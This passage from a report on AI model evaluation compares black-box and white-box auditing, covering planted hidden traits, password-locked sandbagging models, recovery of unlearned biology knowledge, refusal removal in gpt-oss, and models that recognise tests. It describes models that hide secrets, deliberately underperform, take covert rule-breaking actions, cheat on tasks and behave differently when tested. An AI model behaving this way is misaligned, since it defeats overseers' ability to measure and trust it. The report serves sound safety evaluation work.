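In other experiments, methods that used the model's internals came second. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third assumed that the user was of a particular gender. A smaller AI model then had to guess the secret using various tools.

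The most effective tools were black-box. In one, called prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also worked well. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They did much worse with the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that particular word, but improved when the auditor asked for it in another language.

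White-box tools generally beat a baseline in which the auditor saw only a question and its answer, but they did worse than the best black-box attacks. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can refuse a direct question about its secret without representing the secret in its activations, which leaves the tools nothing to find.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, hidden loyalty to Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation, across 56 models. They varied how they planted each behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

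With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and all used a helper model to write many varied prompts:

- continuing raw text, with no chat format (58.0 per cent)
- writing the user's messages (53.2 per cent)
- prefilling (51.6 per cent)

Without the helper model, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the agent used them badly or not at all.

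White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse than it was with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find the scepticism about regulation in 8 runs out of 16, up from 1, but with prefilling by the helper model it did so in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped find this, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

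These results show that a white-box tool isn't automatically better. An evaluator with the weights can also use every black-box technique, so the results don't imply that evaluators are better off with less access. Sheshadri and colleagues added each tool to ordinary chat separately and didn't test an agent with all the tools at once.

Cywiński and colleagues also use "black-box" broadly, for any method that only feeds in text and samples the output. They note that this includes options outside standard API access, such as completing a half-written user message. A customer's chat interface may not allow prefilling or raw text either. Outside evaluators could therefore gain a good deal from a more permissive API, which would be a much smaller concession for a developer than sharing weights.

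### When the internals add information

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate what white-box tools contribute. They worried that earlier comparisons had not separated the effect of better information from the effect of better questioning. A tool that reveals a secret adds nothing if auditors could have learned it by asking good questions.

One experiment used 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Others learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and the rest had no training in explaining. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

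The team also derived a limit on how much a tool can help. If A is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with what the auditor already has, and A′ is the best accuracy with the tool's output added, then

0 ≤ A′ − A ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, measured in nats (a unit like the bit), that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor could already work out from the transcripts, the model's explanation and the new case. If I is 0.02, for example, the tool can add at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule truthfully and in full, I is close to zero for any tool, so no tool can add much.

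The results fit this. The table gives the percentage of decisions that the auditor predicted correctly.

| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No training in explaining | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation (black-box) | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based method (white-box) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
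| Sparse autoencoder features (white-box) | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Asking the model to explain its decisions worked best when the explanations were true and did harm when they were misleading. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact influenced a decision, helped in all three conditions. The other white-box tools mostly identified facts in the input, which the auditor could already see. Zhong and colleagues also found that relevance patching helped most when examples were scarce. With three decisions instead of ten, its advantage grew to about 10 points where explanations were missing or misleading. An evaluator with tight query limits might therefore benefit more from gradient access than one who can run unlimited tests.

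The formula's lower limit of zero applies to an ideal auditor, who would ignore a useless tool, but real auditors may use it anyway. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent a tool that altered activations to make models more honest, its success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them.

### Does finding a planted trait predict finding a natural one?

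All these experiments rely on traits that someone deliberately trained into a model, whereas the flaws evaluators most want to find in a new frontier model arise unintentionally. If deliberately trained traits leave different traces from unintended ones, the experiments may overstate or understate the benefit of deeper access.

There is good evidence that the way researchers plant a trait changes an audit's result. Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk with seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirk far more easily in some versions than in others, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk. Quirks mixed into a model's normal training, which is probably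 closer to how natural flaws arise, were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards. They were usually harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

The secret-word experiment had the same problem. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models only on material related to the secret, which made white-box tools look unrealistically good on the secret word. Mixing in unrelated conversations removed most of that advantage.

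Planting a trait can also make white-box tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the training had damaged their general conversational ability. They retrained the models with a gentler method. The more a model recovered, the more the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into likely next words, tended to improve at revealing the hidden rule. This is a correlation, but it means a white-box tool may fail on a model organism partly because training damaged the model.

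The most direct test of natural behaviour is less encouraging for white-box tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour that nobody had planted, mostly in ordinary conversations. In one example, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The model had apparently relied on the variable names and ignored the arithmetic.

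The researchers collected many such cases and asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript. Others could also use one of three white-box tools that had worked in auditing games, including sparse autoencoders and the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English descriptions. None of the tools improved the predictions, even after another AI model spent a night looking for better ways to use them.

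Karvonen and colleagues think planted traits are easier to find because they look out of place. If the concept of gold is active inside a model discussing the weather, an auditor may guess that gold is its secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, such as a variable name. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them.

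This test favours black-box methods in one respect, because it includes only behaviours that a change to the prompt can explain, and anyone who can query the model could make that change and observe the result. The researchers also barred tools that intervene in the model, because using them would come close to running the experiment itself. They tested no gradient-based methods, which had done best in *Pando*. White-box tools matter most for questions that no change of prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently worked out that it was being tested. Those questions have no answer key, so there is no direct way to measure how well the tools answer them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, warn against taking the autoencoder's descriptions at face value. Developers train the autoencoder to write text from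 which a second model can reconstruct the original activation, and a description can make that reconstruction possible while being wrong about what the activation does.

The sandbagging games have a similar limitation. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without reasoning about it first. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might need to reason about it, which would give an auditor who can read that reasoning a better chance of catching it. Such a model might also resist the fine-tuning that exposed Cedar.

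White-box tools helped explain one fault that arose naturally in a frontier model. Šekrst and Geld recount that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Natural language autoencoders suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues later found that an AI model could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An outside evaluator with only API access might also have guessed it, but would have needed the training data to check.

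## Experiments on how far scores move with better elicitation

Elicitation experiments measure how much a model's score rises when evaluators train it further, remove its safeguards or let it use more tokens. The rise is a minimum estimate of how far the weaker test understated the model's capabilities. Auditing games, by contrast, usually end with a verdict on whether a model is hiding something.

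### Password-locked models

Researchers can measure a shortfall exactly only if they know what the model can really do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, arranged this by hiding an ability behind a password:

1. They took a strong model and a much weaker one. For coding, the strong model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion.
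2. They collected answers from both to the same kinds of problem.
3. They trained the strong model to give strong answers if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the weak answers if it didn't.
4. They tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.
5. They compared the resulting score with the score the model got with the password.

The share of the hidden ability that a method recovers is

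(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20 when locked, 60 with the password and 50 after elicitation, the method has recovered 75 per cent.

Fine-tuning worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject often unlocked ability in others too, even when each had its own password.

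The method needs good examples, though. When the team used demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models did better than that model but often stayed far below their full ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic tried to bring out Claude 3's dangerous abilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude. Without demonstrations, an evaluator can still use reinforcement learning to reward the model's correct answers. This often worked on coding, but on maths the locked model produced correct answers so rarely that there was almost nothing to reward.

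Natural failures of elicitation may be harder to fix than these locks. In a toy version of the experiment, small models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The team also did not specifically try to make the locks resist clever prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence of what an evaluator could achieve with queries alone.

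### Prompts, fine-tuning and activation access compared

Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it runs, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Some of their models had only a password lock. Others were also "circuit-broken", meaning that further training had diverted the activations behind the hidden ability. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

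Le and colleagues then found that a different kind of steering does work on password locks. They averaged a model's activations when it was performing honestly and when it was underperforming, and used the difference to define a direction, v. Ordinary steering adds some amount of v to an activation h. Their method, reference-grafting, replaces the activation's position along v with the honest value, t:

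h → h − (h · v)v + tv

In one small model, the position was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly +31, about 61 per cent of the way from locked to unlocked, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to 0 therefore recovered only 26 per cent of the hidden ability, while setting it to +68 recovered nearly all of it.

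Across eleven password-locked models, reference-grafting recovered 94 to 101 per cent, where 100 per cent means the model did as well as it did with the password. This matched fine-tuning. Reference-grafting recovered 94 and 99 per cent on two models that Hofstätter's team had released, but only 44 per cent on a third, and it failed on circuit-broken models.

Reference-grafting needs a few examples of the model performing honestly, but not correct answers to the test. For the password-locked models, the researchers got these examples by using the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging may find it easier to write some correct answers and fine-tune on them. Honest examples are easier to get if the model underperforms only when it detects a test. Le and colleagues trained one model to do this, and used its activations on prompts with no sign of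 a test as the honest examples. Reference-grafting recovered about 99 per cent of the model's hidden ability.

### Getting back knowledge that training had suppressed

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that knowledge evaluators could recover. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter model, saved versions at several stages, and tested 65 models in all. They ran five attacks that changed only the input and six that tampered with the models' activations or weights.

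The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the original model and four of the altered models answered correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26 | 28 | 66 |
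| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 |

An evaluator who could only change the input would probably have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, but tampering showed that most of it was still there. TAR resisted tampering best, but the model then had trouble writing fluently, so few developers would want to use it.

The comparison understates the disadvantage of an API-only team, because two of the five input attacks use gradients, which an API doesn't provide. However, fine-tuning could teach a model the subject instead of uncovering what it already knew. That probably explains little of the effect here, because the fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

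Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of 65 models. AISI then contributed a private input attack that the rest of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract. AISI's attack got more out of the other five models, so the estimate isn't a strict upper bound. All the unlearning results come from variants of one fairly small model.

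### Removing safeguards from gpt-oss

OpenAI measured a similar gap on its own gpt-oss model before publishing the weights in August 2025. To estimate the worst misuse that could follow release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained internal versions to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

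The retrained model refused almost no unsafe requests. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the release version scored 0 because it always refused, while the retrained model scored above the human-expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, a test that had caused few refusals even before retraining.

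On the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused a task, and retraining made little difference. Scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it got hints. The team tried several other elicitation methods, and none added more than four percentage points.

Removing safeguards can change a score completely or not at all, depending on how often the test triggers refusals. A team with only API access can still count the refusals. If a model refuses two questions in a hundred, a helpful-only version can gain at most two points by answering them.

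The biology result doesn't isolate the effect of removing refusals, because the team trained the model in biology at the same time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better training data or scaffolds might have raised the scores further. OpenAI had an interest in a low result, since the study contributed to its decision to release the model. However, results were similar on four outside biology tests from SecureBio, where the retrained model performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 on average.

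### How much of the gap is only a budget gap

Token limits, as well as access, can make two evaluators' scores differ. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' time horizon on its hacking tasks, at an 80 per cent success rate, rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. Two teams with identical access could therefore report figures that differ sevenfold. Progress also looks faster at the higher limit. The trend for models released over the preceding year was about 60 per cent steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

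The effect is so large because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these determine the time horizon.

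AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points on average. Each gain costs more than the last, but the sums are still modest. In AISI's experiment, attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed would cost about $3,500.

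Outside hacking, the benefit varies. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones, and averaged the gain over six models:

| Benchmark | Typical token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
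| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small mainly because evaluators already allow large token budgets for them. When AISI instead started from 1 million tokens, raising the limit to 10 million improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, typical budgets are tiny, but far larger ones still barely help. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

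The rules of the test also affect scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised the success rate by 9 points when they got no feedback and by 25 when they were told whether each answer was right. A team with only API access can run either version, but giving feedback makes sense only if a real user could also tell whether an answer was right, as a hacker can when an attack works. Someone asking an obscure factual question usually doesn't know whether the answer is correct.

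Outside teams also largely control the scaffold. One important feature is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that the model can keep working. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks with compaction, so testing without it would underestimate the model's capabilities.

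Cheating can still inflate the result, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR cut its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers identified the successes that came from cheating.

### When the model knows it is a test

Money can't fix a test that the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves 20 per cent of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 10 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of the tests, they will show misbehaviour 15 per cent of the time, which is 5 points too low. More generally,

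underestimate = a × (r − s)

where a is the share of tests the model recognises, r is the rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing, and s is the rate when it suspects a test. The formula assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. Evaluators need evidence about both parts: how often models recognise tests, and how much their behaviour changes when they do.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways that AISI measures whether a model recognises tests. Unprompted awareness is when the model mentions being tested in its reasoning or output, and prompted awareness is when it can tell tests from real use if asked. The two can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) recounts AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5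 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, but it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent. An evaluator who could read the reasoning but never asked might have concluded that awareness had fallen. Asking can mislead too, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the test.

#### Does awareness change behaviour?

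Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to test how thoughts about being tested affect its behaviour. When they removed these thoughts, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such thoughts in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Montoya, Haskins and Adams examined whether models still behave differently in tests when their reasoning doesn't mention a test. They trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They regenerated the models' reasoning until their monitor found no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. Reasoning that never mentions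 a test therefore doesn't prove that a model is behaving as it would in ordinary use. Because the researchers trained this habit into the models, the numbers don't show how often it arises without such training.

Other results suggest that awareness often matters less. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing explicit awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect may also depend on the test's perceived purpose. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than a test of its safety.

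One direct test of whether a model would deliberately underperform gave a reassuring result for capability estimates. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning showed signs that it was aware of being tested in 52 per cent of these samples, but it still answered at least 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Recognising a test therefore doesn't always lead a model to underperform. The result is less reassuring if the model suspected that the threat was part of the test, because it would then have had no reason to act on it.

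#### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that outside evaluators can no longer rely on black-box tests for risks such as deception. A deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release. Reading the model's reasoning reveals only the awareness of being tested that it states, and training may teach models to state less of it. Apollo expects activations to be harder to disguise. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8 per cent.

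Apollo asks for raw reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions with fewer safeguards, activations, and the ability to steer a model so that it treats a test as real use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026) supports the last request. Hua et al. trained a model to write type hints when it was being tested, then steered it to behave as it would in ordinary use. They built the steering vector from the model before this training, so an evaluator wouldn't need to know about the type hints in advance.

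Detecting test awareness from activations is less promising so far. Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's earlier activations, using ten simple classifiers and two newer kinds of interpretability tool. None was reliably better than chance. The model mostly flagged exam-style questions and rarely flagged safety tests, so these methods might do better or worse on the tests that matter most to Apollo.

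*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap between models' activations and what they wrote. In six open-weight models, a classifier applied to the activations could partly separate test prompts from ordinary conversations, but its scores barely correlated with whether a model mentioned a test (0.19 at most). The models rarely mentioned tests, so there were few mentions for the scores to correlate with. The classifier may also have detected other differences between the two kinds of prompt, rather than whether the model recognized a test.

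Apollo says evaluators must assume that a model's awareness of being tested always materially affects black-box results, which is more than this evidence supports. Its argument for equal access is stronger. If a developer steers its model during internal safety tests and relies on the results, outsiders can't properly check those results unless they can steer the model too. Some of what Apollo wants requires less than white-box access. For the o3 experiment, the researchers had to read and edit the model's reasoning, which a developer could allow through a more permissive API.

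### What an API-only team can fix

The table assumes an ordinary commercial account that doesn't offer fine-tuning and hides the model's full reasoning.

| Cause of the shortfall | Can an API-only team close it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tokens or attempts | Yes, with money, unless usage limits or deadlines prevent it | Higher limits and more time |
| Weak scaffold | Mostly, with skilled engineers | The developer's guidance on setting up the model |
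| Refusals | Partly, with prompts that get past them | A helpful-only model |
| Ability hidden by a lock or by unlearning | Sometimes, if the right prompt exists | Fine-tuning, or access to activations |
| Hidden ability that evaluators can neither demonstrate nor recognise | No | Nothing tested so far; fine-tuning needs good examples or a way to score answers |
| Awareness that appears in the reasoning | Partly, with more realistic tests | The raw chain of thought and permission to edit it |
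| Unspoken awareness | Partly, with more realistic tests, but the team can't confirm that they worked | Steering; detection from activations isn't yet reliable |

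## Real assessments of the same model by several outside bodies

Conclusions about a new frontier model can't be checked against a known answer, as they could for the altered models in the experiments. The closest substitute is to compare what several bodies concluded about the same model. Before attributing a difference to access, though, a reader needs to know how much evaluators differ when they have the same access.

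### Same access, different scores

Evaluators' results barely differ on a simple test. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, on one model from each of eight developers. It compared its results with the scores the developers had reported, except for Mistral, where it used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
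|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

No developer's score differed from Epoch's by more than Epoch's threshold for significance, which was about twice the standard error of its own score, or roughly 4 to 6 points. The check could have missed a small exaggeration by any one developer, but on average the developers' scores were only 0.7 points higher than Epoch's.

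Evaluators have far more choices to make when they test agents. In a separate review of benchmarking practice, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score on a popular coding benchmark by up to 11 per cent, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 per cent. An open model's score also depends on which company hosts it. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch scored as failures in this experiment. In one case, the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss never reached the host, so the model scored the same at all three levels.

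Faulty grading software can give agents different scores for the same work. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests agents on an airline customer-service benchmark. HAL's general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for the benchmark by 13 points. The benchmark grades an attempt only after the conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often signed off in a way that didn't count as an ending. HAL therefore graded only 51 per cent of the general-purpose agent's attempts, compared with 98 per cent of the other agent's, and recorded ungraded attempts as failures.

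Liu graded the missing attempts from HAL's saved records, without rerunning any agent. The general agent's success rate rose from 30 to 43 per cent, and the gap disappeared. Part of this gain is weak evidence of ability, because many of the tasks required no change to the database, and the benchmark passes an agent that leaves such a database alone. On tasks that did require a change, the rate rose from 28 to 33 per cent. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error, and also that HAL had counted some costs twice in 70 of the 134 runs Liu checked, which would have misled readers comparing the agents' budgets.

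#### Four ways to score the same runs

Evaluators can also disagree because they check the same work against different information. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im ran agents 2,160 times on airline and retail tasks where they could change customer records, subject to a written policy. Im scored every run in four ways, then compared the results with human verdicts on a sample of 120 runs.

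| Scoring method | What it used | Estimated agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | The correct final records and required actions | 77% |
| AI judge | The transcript and log of the agent's actions | 50% |
| The same AI judge with the policy | The transcript, log and policy document | 52% |
| Simple rule | Whether the task called for a change to the records, and whether the agent made one | 66% |

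The AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when it judged a run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 per cent of runs. It passed about 96 per cent of all runs, and a judge that passed every run would have agreed with the benchmark on 53.4 per cent. An evaluator relying on this judge would have had reproducible results with almost no information about which runs had succeeded.

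In 11 of the sampled runs, the agent made a change that the policy prohibited, such as cancelling a booking that the airline should have refused to cancel. The judge passed all 11, even when it was given the policy. The simple rule, which doesn't use a model, caught all 11. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, but the strongest judge Im tried still passed 6 of the 11. When it was given the policy, that judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

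The human verdicts were not clear-cut either. In 84 per cent of runs, the two annotators, one of whom was Im, agreed about whether the agent had handled the task correctly. Their agreement about whether it had followed the policy was initially 65 per cent, and rose to 74 per cent after a meeting to clarify the criteria.

#### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have run joint tests partly to find out how much such choices matter. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, run by institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. The institutes were more interested in testing methods than in scores. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore's institute ran two agents on the same tasks in nine languages, and human annotators and two AI judges graded the results. According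 to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the UK's AISI led the other part, on cybersecurity, and three of the network's members ran its tests.

The institutes measured disagreement between judges and people as

discrepancy rate = runs on which the AI judge and the human disagree / runs the human could grade

The annotators could see the AI judges' verdicts while they worked, which may have drawn them towards agreement and lowered the rate. Im's annotators saw no other verdicts. The institutes also had to decide what counts as safe. For example, when a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, they failed an agent that refused the whole task, because the user's request was harmless. Another evaluator could reasonably have passed that agent. In a follow-up on data leaks, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI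 (2026) note that automated and human grading may differ because people disagree about a task and its context.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased reasoning model, o3, had solved just over 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. No earlier model had solved more than about 2 per cent. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported about 10 per cent. Some commentators accused OpenAI of misleading the public.

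| | OpenAI's test, December 2024 | Epoch AI's test, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of o3 | Unreleased | Public release |
| Computing per problem | High, amount unpublished | Within what the public model allowed |
| Problem set | 180 problems | 290 problems |
| Score | Just over 25% | About 10% |

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing or an easier selection of problems. The problem set alone can't explain the gap. Ten per cent of 290 is 29 problems. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180, the released model would have scored only 16 per cent on OpenAI's set. (This assumes that the larger set included the smaller one.)

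Differences in model version and computing must therefore account for much of the gap. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its own puzzles in December, said the released model was different and used less computing. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the release for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower figure for o3, close to Epoch's later result, and the company had said the headline score came from aggressive computing settings. Nobody has published runs that vary one factor at a time, so the separate effects of version and computing are unknown.

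OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions, an arrangement Epoch disclosed only when OpenAI announced o3. Some people suspected that OpenAI had trained on them, although Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to. Epoch's test through the API was a good guide to what customers would get, but it couldn't show whether the December score was genuine, because that would have required testing the December model.

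### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work, so most outsiders could not use an ordinary account to check the company's claims.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that METR and Epoch AI both tested the model before release, but its account of those tests does not include the terms of access or each group's findings. It then describes tests of an early snapshot without naming who ran them. Anthropic had a helpful-only version of the model but does not say whether these testers received it. Anthropic did give external reviewers further details that the public did not get about the research behind an upward bend in its capability trend.

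AISI published its own results in April, which The Decoder summarises in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI tested a newer checkpoint in May, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence.

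| Assessor | Version | Access, time and budget | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Not stated | Access before release, terms not stated | Time horizon of at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours) |
| Unnamed tester of AI research ability | Early snapshot | Very short of time, other terms not stated | Rediscovered 4 of 5 research insights; Claude Opus 4.6 found 2 |
| Unnamed tester of hacking ability | Early snapshot | Not stated | Completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert over 10 hours |
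| AISI, April | Earlier checkpoint | 100 million tokens per simulated attack | 73% on expert hacking exercises; completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI, May | Newer checkpoint | 100 million tokens per simulated attack | Completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10 |
| Epoch AI, June | Early and April versions | Public results only | About 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking ability (90% interval 3 to 13 months) |

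#### The research task and the shortage of time

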